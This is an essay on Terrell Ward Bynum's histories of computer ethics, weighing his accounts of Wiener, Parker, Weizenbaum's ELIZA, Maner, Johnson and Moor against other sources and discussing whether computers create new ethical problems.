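# Terrell Ward Bynum's History of Computer Ethics after Norbert Wiener

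## Bynum's history of computer ethics and his own part in it

Terrell Ward Bynum (born 1941) is an American philosopher who wrote the best-known histories of computer ethics, the study of ethical problems that computers create, transform or make worse. Before he came to the subject in the late 1970s, he had translated the logician Gottlob Frege and founded *Metaphilosophy*, a journal about the nature and methods of philosophy. From 1999 onward he published a series of articles, encyclopedia entries and handbook chapters on how the field of computer ethics came to exist. He begins its history in the 1940s with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who apparently did not think he was creating a branch of ethics, and follows it to the point where the field had its own textbooks, journals and conferences.

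Bynum is part of the history he tells. In *The Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics*, Himma and Tavani (2008) describe him as one of the field's "pioneers", who helped to establish it as an independent area of applied ethics in the 1980s. He worked alongside several of the main figures in his history, which is an advantage for a historian, but his account calls for some care because he organised several of the events and is also the chief witness to them.

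Applied ethics is the branch of philosophy that brings moral theory to practical fields such as medicine or business. In Bynum's account, it relies mainly on two theories. Utilitarianism, which the English philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill developed, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness for everyone it affects. Kantian ethics, named after the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, holds that people must act only on principles that everyone could follow, and must never treat a person merely as a means. If a hospital wanted to sell its patient database, a utilitarian would weigh the income and the medical discoveries against the harm to patients, while a Kantian would ask whether the hospital was using patients without their consent.

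The scope of "computer ethics" is less settled. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Ethics* (2001), Bynum distinguishes a narrow sense from a broad one. In the narrow sense, computer ethics is the work of professional philosophers who apply theories like Bentham's and Kant's to computers. The broad sense also includes professional codes of conduct, computer law, public policy, corporate ethics and parts of sociology and psychology. Bynum uses the broad sense in his histories, so they include Wiener, who was a mathematician, Donn Parker, who studied computer crime at a research institute, and Joseph Weizenbaum, who was a computer scientist. A historian who used the narrow sense could leave out all three and begin in the 1970s with the philosopher Walter Maner.

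### The plot

*A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (Bynum 2000) is the most compact version of Bynum's history, and the later versions keep the same outline. In this account, Wiener laid a foundation in the 1940s and early 1950s, but almost nobody built on it. Interest revived in the mid-1960s, Maner named the field in 1976, and rapid growth began in 1985.

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). During the Second World War he worked on an antiaircraft gun that had to track a fast plane, predict its path and pass the result to the part that fired the shells. He and his colleagues developed cybernetics, the science of control and communication through feedback in animals and machines, out of this work. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he pointed out that a computer could handle more than numbers. It could take input from photoelectric cells or thermometers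 and drive motors with its output, and so serve as the nervous system of an automatic factory. He expected this to lead to a "second industrial revolution" that would take decades and affect every part of life. Bynum considers *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) the founding book of computer ethics. He finds in it four principles of justice, a method for hard cases and an account of the purpose of a human life, which is to flourish as the kind of information-processing being that humans are. In a short essay on Wiener, Bynum lays out the method in steps: identify the case, clarify vague terms, apply the society's existing laws and customs where they fit, and revise them in the light of justice and human purpose where they do not. Bynum named the four principles himself (freedom, equality, benevolence and minimum infringement of freedom). He also reconstructed the numbered steps from the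 way Wiener argues, since Wiener left no commentary on his procedure.

Wiener's work on computer ethics was then neglected. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, his later rewrite of the encyclopedia entry, Bynum attributes this to Wiener being too far ahead of other scholars, many of whom thought him an eccentric indulging in flights of fantasy. Bynum adds that Maner did not know Wiener's work on these questions when he proposed the field in 1976. Van den Hoven and Weckert, in *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy* (2008), credit Bynum with first bringing Wiener's importance to the attention of people in the field. Deborah Johnson, who wrote the field's first major textbook, does not name Wiener when she describes its beginnings in her foreword to Himma and Tavani's handbook. She identifies Weizenbaum's 1976 book as the first extended work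 on the deep social implications of computers.

"Founder" is therefore an odd word for Wiener. It usually means someone whose work others took up, and by Bynum's own account the people who built the discipline mostly did not take up Wiener's. Bynum can defend the claim that Wiener reached the questions decades early and had good tools for answering them, which anyone can test against Wiener's books. A claim of influence would need evidence that Parker, Maner or Johnson drew on Wiener, and Bynum reports that Maner, at least, did not.

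Events, more than philosophy, revived computer ethics in the mid-1960s. Criminals had begun to use computers in bank robberies and other crimes, which drew Parker's attention. Citizens worried about what government agencies could learn from computer files. By the mid-1970s, legislatures in America and Europe had passed laws on privacy and computer crime, and professional computing societies were adopting codes of conduct. Weizenbaum had also been alarmed by the way people confided in ELIZA, his simple program that imitated a psychotherapist.

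Maner came up with the name "computer ethics" while teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia. He noticed that cases often changed character when a computer was involved, and concluded that the subject needed its own branch of applied ethics. Bynum calls 1985 the "watershed year" because it brought both Johnson's textbook and James Moor's article "What Is Computer Ethics?". He says the field then grew exponentially, but he uses the word figuratively. He names many new conferences, research centres, journals, courses and professorships, but gives no yearly counts from which to calculate a growth rate.

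The 2000 essay moves from history to argument at the end, where Bynum compares two predictions that computer ethics will disappear as a separate subject. Krystyna Górniak-Kocikowska, a philosopher who spoke at a 1995 conference that Bynum helped to organise, expected computer ethics to grow into a global ethic and displace "local" theories such as Bentham's and Kant's. She reasoned that computer networks cross every border, so rules for using them will not work unless nearly everyone on earth respects them. In 1999, Johnson predicted nearly the reverse. She expected the old theories to stay in place and computer problems to become ordinary moral problems that need no special name.

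Bynum groups Wiener, Maner and Górniak as thinkers who saw computers as ethically revolutionary, and contrasts them with Johnson. This gives the revolutionary side a distinguished predecessor. The grouping fits Wiener's forecast of a remade society reasonably well, but it fits less well with the method Bynum finds in Wiener's books, which starts from a society's existing laws and customs and changes them only when they fail. That is a rather conservative way to handle a new case, and Johnson could accept most of it. Bynum might reply that a cautious method can still lead to radical conclusions once technology has changed enough, but he does not address the point in the essay.

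### Bynum's own part

Bynum entered the field in 1978, when he attended one of Maner's workshops. By the following year he had developed teaching materials and a university course of his own. In the early 1980s he gave talks and ran workshops at conferences across America, helped Maner publish a teaching guide, and wrote an article on the subject, "A Discipline in its Infancy", for the *Dallas Morning News* in January 1982. He was still editor of *Metaphilosophy* in 1985, when he published a special issue of the journal on computers and ethics. Johnson gives this account some outside support in her foreword, where she also singles out the special issue and says that it made the first philosophical works on the subject more available to philosophers.

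Bynum joined Southern Connecticut State University in 1987, and in the rewritten Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he gives that year for the founding of its Research Center on Computing & Society, which he directed. The university's own papers give later dates. Connecticut State University's *Resolution concerning a Center on Computing and Society* (1989) records that the trustees first authorised a centre on 13 January 1989, after the computer science and philosophy departments had proposed to commit themselves to the subject. The Connecticut State University System's *Continuation of the Center for Computing and Society* (2006) dates the centre's start to 1988 and its official designation to 1989. Bynum probably counts from his own arrival, when the centre was still a plan. The difference doesn't affect the larger history, but it shows that his dates for his own projects need checking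 like anyone else's.

The trustees had given the centre three years to live unless they renewed it. Its large public event fell inside that period. In August 1991 Bynum and Maner held the National Conference on Computing and Values at the university, with money from the National Science Foundation, the American government's agency for funding research. Planning it had taken the two of them and more than a dozen scholars from several disciplines. By Bynum's count 400 people came, from thirty-two American states and seven other countries. They included computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers, psychologists, journalists and public officials, and the sessions dealt with:

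- computer security
- privacy
- the ownership of intellectual property
- computing for people with disabilities
- the teaching of computer ethics

Over the next two years the organisers sent the resulting monographs and videos to hundreds of colleges and universities. In his 2001 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bynum calls the event the first international multidisciplinary conference on computer ethics and says that many people saw it as a major milestone. Both judgements may be right, but Bynum was one of the organisers, and he does not name the people who saw it that way. The trustees renewed the centre in 1992.

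In 1995, Bynum and Simon Rogerson of De Montfort University in England organised ETHICOMP95, which Bynum describes as the first computer ethics conference in Europe. People from fourteen countries attended. It became a series held roughly every eighteen months, first around Europe and later as far away as Japan, China and Argentina. There is also a record of the series outside Bynum's own writings, in which Connecticut State University System staff counted nine ETHICOMP conferences that Southern Connecticut had co-sponsored by 2006. According to LittleSis' *Terrell Bynum*, an unsigned biography and so a weak source, he has also chaired the American Philosophical Association's committee on philosophy and computers and the professional ethics committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society of computing professionals.

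In 1999 Bynum and Rogerson helped two Australian scholars, John Weckert and Christopher Simpson, set up an Australian institute for computer ethics and its first conference, in Melbourne. Bynum gave a keynote address on Wiener there in July.

### The histories and their dates

That address opened a decade of historical writing. The main texts overlap a good deal, and several have titles that are easy to confuse.

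- "The Foundation of Computer Ethics" is the Melbourne lecture of July 1999. The ACM's periodical *Computers and Society* printed an article under the same title in 2000, and Bynum (2000), in *The foundation of computer ethics*, runs to eight pages. He cites the lecture elsewhere when he summarises what Wiener's 1950 book contains.
- "The Development of Computer Ethics as a Philosophical Field of Study" appeared in 1999 in the first issue of an Australian journal of applied ethics. It has twenty-nine pages.
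- "A Very Short History of Computer Ethics" came out in summer 2000 in an American Philosophical Association newsletter, and gave philosophers a quick overview.
- The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry dates from August 2001. It is a reference article for students, with milestones by decade, rival definitions and sample topics. Bynum later rewrote it under a new title, and the bibliography of the rewritten entry reaches 2014.
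- Bynum (2001), in *Computer Ethics: Its Birth and Its Future*, needed only four pages of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. According to its abstract, the article covers some historical milestones, from Wiener to Maner, and then the two predictions by Górniak-Kocikowska and Johnson.
- *Milestones in the History of Information and Computer Ethics* (2008) is a handbook chapter that goes figure by figure, with sections on Wiener, Maner, Johnson and Moor, and then on later thinkers such as Donald Gotterbarn and Luciano Floridi.
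- *The Historical Roots of Information and Computer Ethics* (2010) is another handbook chapter, and it opens on a much larger scale. Bynum sets the information revolution beside Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, as a change in how human beings see themselves.

Readers following up a reference can easily confuse the two handbooks, which have similar titles and each have a chapter 2 by Bynum. "Milestones" is in Wiley's *The Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics*, edited by Himma and Tavani. "The Historical Roots" is in Floridi's *Cambridge Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics*, from Cambridge University Press. The bibliography of Bynum's own rewritten encyclopedia entry wrongly assigns "The Historical Roots", the 2010 chapter, to Wiley-Blackwell. Catalogues also date "Milestones" to 2009 and the online version of "The Historical Roots" to 2012. A third book, the 2008 collection edited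 by van den Hoven and Weckert, opens with a Bynum chapter on Wiener alone.

Bynum's history was taught as early as September 2001, when Jim Rogers (2001) set reading questions on another Bynum text, "Ethics and the Information Revolution", for a senior computer science seminar. Rogers listed the people through whom Bynum traces the field: Wiener, Parker, Weizenbaum, Maner, Moor, Johnson, Bynum himself and Rogerson.

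## 1964 to 1979: Donn Parker on computer crime and Joseph Weizenbaum on ELIZA

Parker and Weizenbaum follow Wiener on that list, and in Bynum's history they help end the years of neglect. Parker (1929–2021) had studied mathematics and managed programmers. Weizenbaum (1923–2008), whose family fled Nazi Germany when he was thirteen, had helped build a cheque-processing system for the Bank of America before MIT hired him in 1963.

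### Parker and the ACM's rules

In his 2001 entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bynum writes that Parker "of SRI International" began to examine how computer professionals misused computers in the mid-1960s. Parker collected examples, published an article on ethical rules in 1968 and headed the development of the ACM's first Code of Professional Conduct, which Bynum dates to 1973. In 2000, Bynum had written that Parker proposed a code to the ACM after computer crimes caught his attention, and that the ACM then made him head of a committee to write one.

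Bynum's history gives the wrong employer for Parker in the mid-1960s. Parker joined SRI, a research institute in California, only in 1969, according to Jeffrey Yost's obituary for the Charles Babbage Institute, *Donn B. Parker (1929-2021)*. The IEEE Computer Society's *Donn B. Parker* says he worked at the computer manufacturer Control Data from 1962 until then. He was therefore a manager in industry when he took up ethics on the side. In his 1968 article, *Rules of Ethics in Information Processing*, he calls himself "only an amateur philosopher of ethics", after two years of part-time study.

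Parker also reports there that the ACM's Council had already adopted a set of ethical guidelines on 11 November 1966, a step that Bynum leaves out. Parker evidently contributed a lot to the guidelines, since he chaired the ACM's Professional Standards and Practices Committee and thanks a colleague, Louis Fein, for helping him to develop the text. The guidelines, which the ACM adapted from an engineers' code, contain twelve rules about a member's relations with the public, employers and clients, and other professionals. For example, a member should have proper regard for the public's privacy, oppose exaggerated claims about computers, and warn an employer of the likely consequences of overruling the member's professional judgment.

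The immediate reason for the guidelines was that in July 1966 the ACM had begun to ask two members to vouch for each applicant's "ethical conduct", which nobody had defined. Parker also feared that a scandal could break at any time, and he thought the press and the government were ready for one. Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina warned in 1967 that strict laws would follow if the industry did not restrain itself, and found it "heartening" to learn that the ACM had acted.

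The Council chose the word "guidelines" to avoid suggesting that it would enforce them. Parker agreed. If a member complained that his employer was forcing him to act unethically, he said, the ACM could not properly investigate the complaint, punish the employer or protect the member's job. Fein thought that one set of rules for scientists, industrialists, consultants, employees and academics was ludicrous, because they owed different things to society. The ACM's president, Anthony Oettinger, replied that some misconduct was clear under any reasonable code, and that the ACM could start there.

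So the code that Bynum calls the first had a predecessor. In May 1969 Parker, who was also the ACM's secretary, reported on the cost of changing the existing rules, according to an abstract of Communications of the ACM's *News* (1969). Ronald Anderson, who worked on a later revision, writes in Southern Connecticut State University's *Computing & Privacy* that the ACM developed its code between 1969 and 1972 and the Council adopted it in 1973. The ACM files the code under 1972. Bynum's date is therefore sound as the date of adoption, and calling the code "first" is defensible if guidelines do not count as a code, which was the Council's view in 1966.

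Parker probably also led the second project, but his leadership of it is less well documented. He chaired the relevant committee when the work began, and CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, lists him as a member of the ACM's Council until 1974. Bynum is the source for the claim that Parker headed the work throughout. In *The History of Digital Ethics*, Müller places the guidelines first and describes Parker as pushing the agenda in the following years. That order is correct, but Müller understates Parker's contribution to the 1966 text.

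### The collected cases and the 1977 workshop

Parker's 1968 article describes only one computer crime in detail. A 23-year-old programmer ran the checking-account program for a bank in Minneapolis where he had an account. In June 1966 he expected to be overdrawn by $334 for a few days, so he altered the program to leave his account out of its overdraft reports. By September he owed $1,357. Then the computer broke down, and the staff caught him when they processed the accounts by hand. He repaid the money and received a suspended sentence in January 1967, in what Parker calls the first federal case about the criminal use of a computer.

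A Minneapolis newspaper reported the case in October 1966, shortly before the ACM adopted its guidelines, so the case may have contributed to their adoption. But the membership rule that required a definition was older. Bynum's 2000 version, in which crime leads to the code, seems to reverse the order, at least for the first set of rules. Parker did his systematic collecting of cases at SRI, where he wrote *Computer Abuse Perpetrators and Vulnerabilities of Computer Systems* (Parker 1975), a report for the National Science Foundation that profiled offenders. His book *Crime by Computer* followed in 1976. His case files are now in his archived papers, and Yost considers him the first serious researcher to study computer crime extensively.

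Bynum's best-known line about Parker quotes him as saying that "when people entered the computer center they left their ethics at the door." The quotation comes from a 1992 video programme that Bynum made with John Fodor, so Parker was looking back after about twenty-five years. He wrote nothing so sharp in his 1968 article, where he says that human nature leads everyone to break ethical rules to some degree. The line also fits poorly with what he told Yost in 2003, which was that the convicts he had interviewed had rarely set out to be computer criminals. Usually they had some skill and access, fell into money or family trouble, and tried a crime they thought they could get away with. The Minneapolis programmer is a good example, since he seems to have had an ordinary motive and an unusual opportunity.

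In 1977 Parker ran a workshop that bears more directly on whether computer people notice ethical questions. According to Maner's *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (1996), Parker gave highly trained professionals from several fields 47 invented one-page cases. He asked them to decide whether each act or omission by a character was unethical, was not unethical, or raised no ethical issue. In one case, a police file clerk regularly gives a company the arrest records of its new employees as a favour. Nine of the 33 people who judged this case saw no ethical issue in it. Across the cases, a surprising amount of disagreement remained even after exhaustive discussion.

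Nine out of 33 is 27 per cent, which is a lot for a case that Parker had written as an example of apparent abuse. The result shows that professional training does not guarantee that someone will see an ethical problem in such a case. The percentage cannot be generalised to all computer professionals, because Parker invited the participants instead of choosing them at random. It also does not show that computer professionals were worse than anyone else. Maner says that casual readers blamed them because most of the participants worked in computing, but Parker did not report the professions of the nine. Those who chose "no ethical issue" may also have meant different things by it. Some may have seen no harm, and others may have considered it a legal matter. Parker and two colleagues published a follow-up in 1990 which, according to Maner, fixed some of the problems with the method.

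### Did Parker have a theory?

Bynum judges that Parker relaunched the field, although no "general theoretical framework" informed his work. Maner gives some indirect support for the point about theory. He objects to teaching computer ethics through "horror stories" and cites Parker's reports among the sources of such cases. He argues that these cases show students what to avoid but give them nothing to imitate, and that even many of them together do not provide a coherent idea of the subject.

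Bynum is right if "theory" means a moral theory like Bentham's or Kant's, but the 1968 article does contain a theory of professional duty. In this theory, society trusts a profession, and the profession owes skilled and ethical work in return. The profession also has authority only within its competence. Parker applies this to weapons work. The guidelines tell members to use their skills for "the advancement of human welfare", and a programmer who improves weapons and one who refuses can both appeal to that rule. Parker argues that the ACM should tell the government what computers can and cannot do, and leave the choice about weapons to others, including its own members as citizens.

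Parker consistently applied the same limit to privacy, but the result is less convincing. The ACM's Washington chapter had warned about public and private data banks, asked for technical safeguards, and added that the law must protect individuals. Parker approved of most of this but thought the demand for laws went beyond a technical society's competence. That is debatable, since people who know how a data bank can leak are well placed to say that technical safeguards alone will not be enough.

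Bynum had been more generous in an essay for the Southern Connecticut State University volume. There he describes Parker's method as gathering cases and presenting scenarios, and lists it alongside the methods of sociologists and philosophers as another way to reach the same goal. He also describes "para" computer ethics, named by analogy with a paramedic, as collecting cases, comparing them and making a preliminary assessment, and he considers it vital. He doesn't link Parker to the term, but it fits Parker's work well.

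The claim that Parker "re-launched" the field is harder to assess. He certainly made computer crime a subject for the press and the police, and he trained detectives across America and at Scotland Yard. There is much less evidence that the academics who built computer ethics started from his work. Maner, for example, came to it from medical ethics. John Weckert's 2007 anthology *Computer Ethics* prints Parker's article directly after Wiener and before Weizenbaum, as in Bynum's order, but this may not be independent support, because Weckert refers readers to Bynum for the history of the subject and may have followed him.

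### ELIZA

Bynum dated ELIZA inconsistently. In 2000 he described the privacy and crime laws of the mid-1970s, then wrote that Weizenbaum created the program "at the same time". In 2001 he moved it to the late 1960s, though under the heading "1970s". Weizenbaum published his description of the working program in 1966, the year of the ACM's guidelines. Bynum's account makes *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) sound like a prompt response to the way people treated ELIZA, but the book appeared ten years after that description, and Weizenbaum published articles on computers and society in 1969 and 1972.

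In his 2000 version, Bynum also treats ELIZA as a program for imitating a therapist. ELIZA was a general program for conversation that took its subject from a separate file of rules called a script, and the therapist came from one script, DOCTOR. Bynum's 2001 wording is better because he calls the therapist Weizenbaum's first experiment with the program. Weizenbaum parodied the style of the psychologist Carl Rogers, who let clients do most of the talking, because such a therapist is "free to assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world", according to the 1966 paper, as quoted in *The Limits of Computation*. If a patient mentions a boat, the therapist can ask about it without knowing anything about boats.

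The program worked in a few steps:

1. It read the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords.
2. If it found several keywords, it used the one with the highest rank.
3. It tried the patterns that belonged to that keyword until one fitted, and used the pattern to cut the sentence into numbered parts.
4. It put some of those parts into a ready-made frame and typed the result.

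Weizenbaum's example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me." ELIZA matches this to a pattern made up of any words, then "you", then any words, then "me", which splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reply template for this pattern is "What makes you think I", then the third part, then "you", so ELIZA answers, "What makes you think I hate you". The program needs no information about hatred to do this, and would treat "admire" the same way.

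Ranking the keywords made ELIZA's replies seem shrewder. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "I" comes first, but a reply based on it would only restate the sentence. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I" because people who say "everybody" usually mean someone in particular, so the program could ask, "Who in particular are you thinking of". The insight was Weizenbaum's, and he had written it into the script beforehand. When the program found no keyword, it returned to an earlier topic or made a remark such as "Please go on."

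For decades most programmers knew ELIZA only through later copies, and many believed that Weizenbaum had written it in the programming language Lisp. Researchers eventually found a printout among his papers at MIT, with nearly all the code and an early version of the DOCTOR script. The printout shows that he had used MAD-SLIP, which combined another language, MAD, with his own functions for handling lists, and it confirms that the therapist was a script and not the program itself. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, describe how they ran ELIZA again on an emulation of the original 1960s computer system.

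### The reactions

Weizenbaum knew that a simple program could fool people. His 1962 article "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent" proposed measuring a programmer's success by multiplying the percentage of observers the program fools by the time they take to catch on. He published his methods so that anyone could see how little was behind the illusion. But he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became involved with DOCTOR, including people who knew what it was. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, and after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that very short exposure to a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Others later named this tendency to read understanding into a computer's words the ELIZA effect.

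Bynum reports this fairly, along with the reaction of some psychiatrists, who took the program as evidence that computers would soon provide automated psychotherapy. Weizenbaum's book supports him, quoting the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues, who suggested in 1966 that a computer system might one day handle several hundred patients an hour and so relieve a shortage of therapists. They were writing about a similar program of their own, however, and they said it needed more work before any clinic could use it. Their hope was more cautious than Bynum's summary suggests, but it still disturbed Weizenbaum. He had thought that one person could help another with emotional troubles only by trying to understand them, and these professionals seemed ready to do without that.

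### *Computer Power and Human Reason*

Weizenbaum's book makes two main arguments. The first concerns how people see themselves. He thought computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" older pressures toward a mechanical picture of human beings, in a society that already tended to treat whatever it could not calculate as unreal. He borrowed an example from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the officials behind American policy in Vietnam "did not judge; they calculated". Weizenbaum denied that thinking is information processing, a belief that leads people to expect a better processor to think better. He argued that human judgment grows out of having a body, a childhood and a history among other people, and that no formal procedure captures all of that.

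Weizenbaum's second argument is about what people should let computers do, and it does not depend on any limit to computers' abilities. He grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but says they "ought not be given such tasks". Even if a computer reached the correct decision, it would do so on a basis that no human being should accept. He objected in particular to putting computers in any role that calls for respect, understanding and love between people, because they could only simulate these. In his 1972 article he had also argued that once a computer decides, "no human is any longer responsible" for the result, and the person affected has nobody to argue with.

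John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, reviewed the book in 1976 under the title "An Unreasonable Book". He called it "moralistic and incoherent". He wrote that using a program as a psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science could produce such a program. He also complained that Weizenbaum condemned whole lines of research without saying clearly what was forbidden, and he thought that such moralising invites abuse by people in authority.

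McCarthy and Weizenbaum had already clashed over judges. McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered that there is nothing. Weizenbaum wrote in the book that even asking this was obscene. In the review, McCarthy stood by his answer, provided that "tell" meant "eventually tell" and that the knowledge was something one person could reliably teach another.

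McCarthy and Weizenbaum were partly answering different questions, since McCarthy asked whether the decision would be good and Weizenbaum asked who may make it. A defendant might reasonably care about both. Weizenbaum's case is strongest on accountability, because a verdict that nobody can explain or defend is poor justice even if it is correct. His case is weaker on therapy. If a patient knows that the therapist is a program and gets better, it is hard to say what is wrong with that, and Weizenbaum does not settle the question by calling it obscene. McCarthy's complaint about vagueness also has some force, because Weizenbaum gives vivid examples of forbidden tasks but no reliable test for identifying others.

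Bynum's summary covers the first argument but omits most of the second. In the encyclopedia entry he says Weizenbaum feared that an "information processing model" of human beings was encouraging scientists and the public to see people as mere machines. He does not mention the claim that some decisions should stay with humans however capable computers become, or the argument about responsibility. This is an odd choice for a historian of ethics, because the second argument is about what a hospital or a court should not do, whereas the first is largely a thesis about human nature.

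The part Bynum keeps also raises a difficulty he does not discuss. The ethics he finds in Wiener starts from the idea that humans are information-processing beings, and Weizenbaum wrote his book largely to warn people against thinking of themselves that way. The two views may be compatible, since someone can process information without being *only* an information processor, and Wiener hated to see people used like machine parts. But Bynum presents Wiener as a founder and Weizenbaum as a later milestone in the same tradition, even though their views of what a human being is seem opposed.

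## 1976 to 1996: Walter Maner, Deborah Johnson and James Moor define the field

In 1976, the year Weizenbaum's book appeared, Walter Maner of Old Dominion University began using the name "computer ethics". He wanted the subject to have its own courses, as medical ethics already did. In his 2001 encyclopedia entry, Bynum compares five definitions of the field, including those of Maner, Deborah Johnson and James Moor.

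### Maner names a discipline

Bynum's fullest account of how a medical ethics course gave Maner the idea is in his rewritten entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He adds there that some of the problems seemed wholly new to Maner, who considered the name "information ethics" before settling on "computer ethics". Maner defined the field as the study of ethical problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology". He then tried out a course, mainly for computer science students, who liked it enough to ask him to teach it regularly.

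The three verbs in the definition cover different cases. Computers aggravate the old problem of snooping in medical records, because a snooper can search thousands of them in the time it takes to go through one filing cabinet. Maner later gave ownership as an example of a transformed problem, because "What do I own?" becomes "What exactly is it that I own when I own something?" A created problem is one that nobody could have had before computers, and whether any exist became the subject of a long dispute.

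In a short note in his 1996 paper, Maner writes that he coined the term "computer ethics" in 1976, was ready to design a curriculum by the fall of 1977, and began teaching the course soon afterwards. He does not mention a medical ethics class. This doesn't contradict Bynum, who knew Maner well enough to have heard the story from him, but the evidence for the class is still Bynum's account. Bynum's 1982 newspaper article, *A Discipline in its Infancy*, places Maner at Old Dominion's Institute of Applied Ethics, which is consistent with his having taught medical ethics.

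The two men also give slightly different dates for the Starter Kit, Maner's guide for teachers. Bynum says Maner published it himself in 1978 for people who came to his workshops, and Helvetia Press published it in 1980. Maner mentions only the 1980 publication, which Bynum helped with, so the 1978 version was probably a handout. The kit included a rationale for the course, descriptions for university catalogues, objectives, teaching tips, and discussions of privacy, computer crime, decisions by computers, dependence on technology and professional codes.

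Bynum says that many universities started courses because of Maner, but does not list them. Maner remembers less success. In 1976 he found it hard to convince anyone that "computer ethics" was not an oxymoron, and even after the kit came out, he and Bynum could not interest the academic establishment of either philosophy or computer science in the subject. He writes that they survived as "an underground movement" among members of the American Association of Philosophy Teachers. Both accounts could be true if individual teachers took up the subject while their departments ignored it.

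Maner may not have coined the phrase "computer ethics", since anyone could have put two such ordinary words together, and Bynum wisely claims only that it was not "in common use" before him. People were already writing about the subject. Mitcham (1995), in *Bibliography (Computers, Information and Ethics)*, lists Edmund Berkeley's "The Social Responsibilities of Computer People" from 1962 and a 1970 anthology with a chapter on "Ethical and Moral Issues". Neither title contains the phrase, but that doesn't show that nobody had used it.

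If someone used the term "computer ethics" before Maner, he would lose credit for coining it but little else. His larger contribution was to propose a discipline under that name, with a definition, a course and teaching materials. He seems to have agreed, because in 1996 he called computer ethics "barely fifteen years old", counting from the published Starter Kit. By that count, Wiener, Parker and Weizenbaum all did their best-known work before the discipline existed. Someone else might well have founded it if Maner had not. The philosopher William Rapaport, reviewing an early anthology, thought computer ethics was "inevitable" once business ethics had succeeded and computers were everywhere.

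### Johnson's textbook

Deborah Johnson took her doctorate at the University of Kansas in 1976 and began her career at Old Dominion, according to the unsigned biography *Deborah G. Johnson*. She and Maner were colleagues in the philosophy department there. Maner's claim that computers create wholly new ethical problems interested her because she thought it was false, and in the late 1970s they went through cases together. Johnson thought computers gave old problems a "new twist" but created no unprecedented ones.

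By the early 1980s Johnson had moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where she won a grant to write teaching modules. These grew into *Computer Ethics* (1985), a book of 110 pages. On its first page she writes that computers "pose new versions of standard moral problems and moral dilemmas" and force people to apply ordinary norms in "uncharted realms". The book's main topics were the ownership of software, privacy, the responsibilities of computer professionals, and the fair distribution of technology and power. In later editions she added hacking, technology for people with disabilities, and the Internet.

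In 2001 Bynum called Deborah Johnson's book the first textbook in the field. Elsewhere he calls it the first *major* one, which is safer because Idaho State University's *Teaching Considerations* lists a cheap paperback from 1984, *Computer Ethics: A Guide for the New Age*, by Douglas W. Johnson. Deborah Johnson's book had much more influence, and some of the evidence for this comes from people other than Bynum. Mitcham considered the second edition the best general textbook available in 1995. In SIGCAS's *Outstanding Service Award (2006)*, an interview for the ACM's group on computers and society, Keith Miller recalls that his work on software testing kept leading him to ask "How good is good enough?", a question he could not answer with his formulas. He heard about Johnson's book, contacted her and became her "disciple". He went on to work on codes of ethics for software engineers.

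Also in 1985, Johnson and the philosopher John Snapper edited an anthology, *Ethical Issues in the Use of Computers*. A former philosophy professor who taught from it describes its five parts in *Computer Ethics 1985*, a post on Joho the Blog: professional codes, responsibility, privacy and security, power, and software as property. The anthology includes part of Weizenbaum's book and a reply of sorts, Moor's "Are There Decisions Computers Should Not Make?" Moor sets out Weizenbaum's objection that computers are too alien to human life to make decisions about it, then proposes two practical questions. How has the computer shown that it is competent? And, given our goals and values, why would it be better than a human in this situation? These questions are more useful to a hospital than Weizenbaum's list of forbidden tasks, but they leave out his worry that nobody will be responsible for the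 result.

### Are any of the problems new?

Maner's fullest case that computers raise new ethical problems came in a 1995 conference address, which became his 1996 paper. He argued that computers alter some ethical issues so radically that they deserve separate study and, more strongly, that some issues would never have arisen without computers.

Maner tests each of his examples by looking for an analogy with a machine other than a computer, one from which people's moral intuitions carry over readily. If he can find none, he takes this as evidence that the problem is unique. On 19 September 1989, for example, the computers at a hospital in Washington, D.C., broke down when their count of the days since the start of 1900 reached 32,768, one more than the unit of memory holding it could store. Maner rejects a car's odometer as an analogy because, although it also runs out of digits, the brakes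 still work when it does.

In Maner's example about theft, a hungry man on a train asks every passenger for a slice of salami so thin that they will not miss it, hoping to end up with a sandwich. Similarly, a bank programmer who took half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts would collect $6,000 a year, and each customer would lose six cents. Maner argues that this works only because a computer can move half a cent for far less than half a cent. A heating-oil dealer who kept back one cup from every delivery might need expensive new meters and might not have enough customers to make a profit. Maner calls the programmer's scheme "a kind of stealing that requires no taking" because no victim loses anything that matters to them.

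Johnson (2001) does not discuss this scheme in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, but her theory applies easily to it. She describes computer-ethical issues as "new species of traditional moral issues". Here the traditional issue is theft, and the new species is theft in tiny, automatic amounts that are hard to detect. Traditional ethical theories can deal with it. A utilitarian can add up 100,000 small losses, and a Kantian can object that the programmer is using the customers without their consent. Even Moor, whom Maner cites as an ally, calls a very similar scheme "an ordinary case of stealing". In Moor's version, the programmer collects the fractions of a cent left over when a bank rounds off interest.

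Coin clipping is another analogy, and it is much older than computers. Clippers shaved slivers of silver from the edges of coins and passed the coins on at full value. Hardly anyone missed the silver, but English law still treated clipping as a serious crime. Maner could reply that this fails his test because shears are not a machine, but people's intuitions about theft carry over from shears perfectly well, and it is hard to see why an analogy should need a machine.

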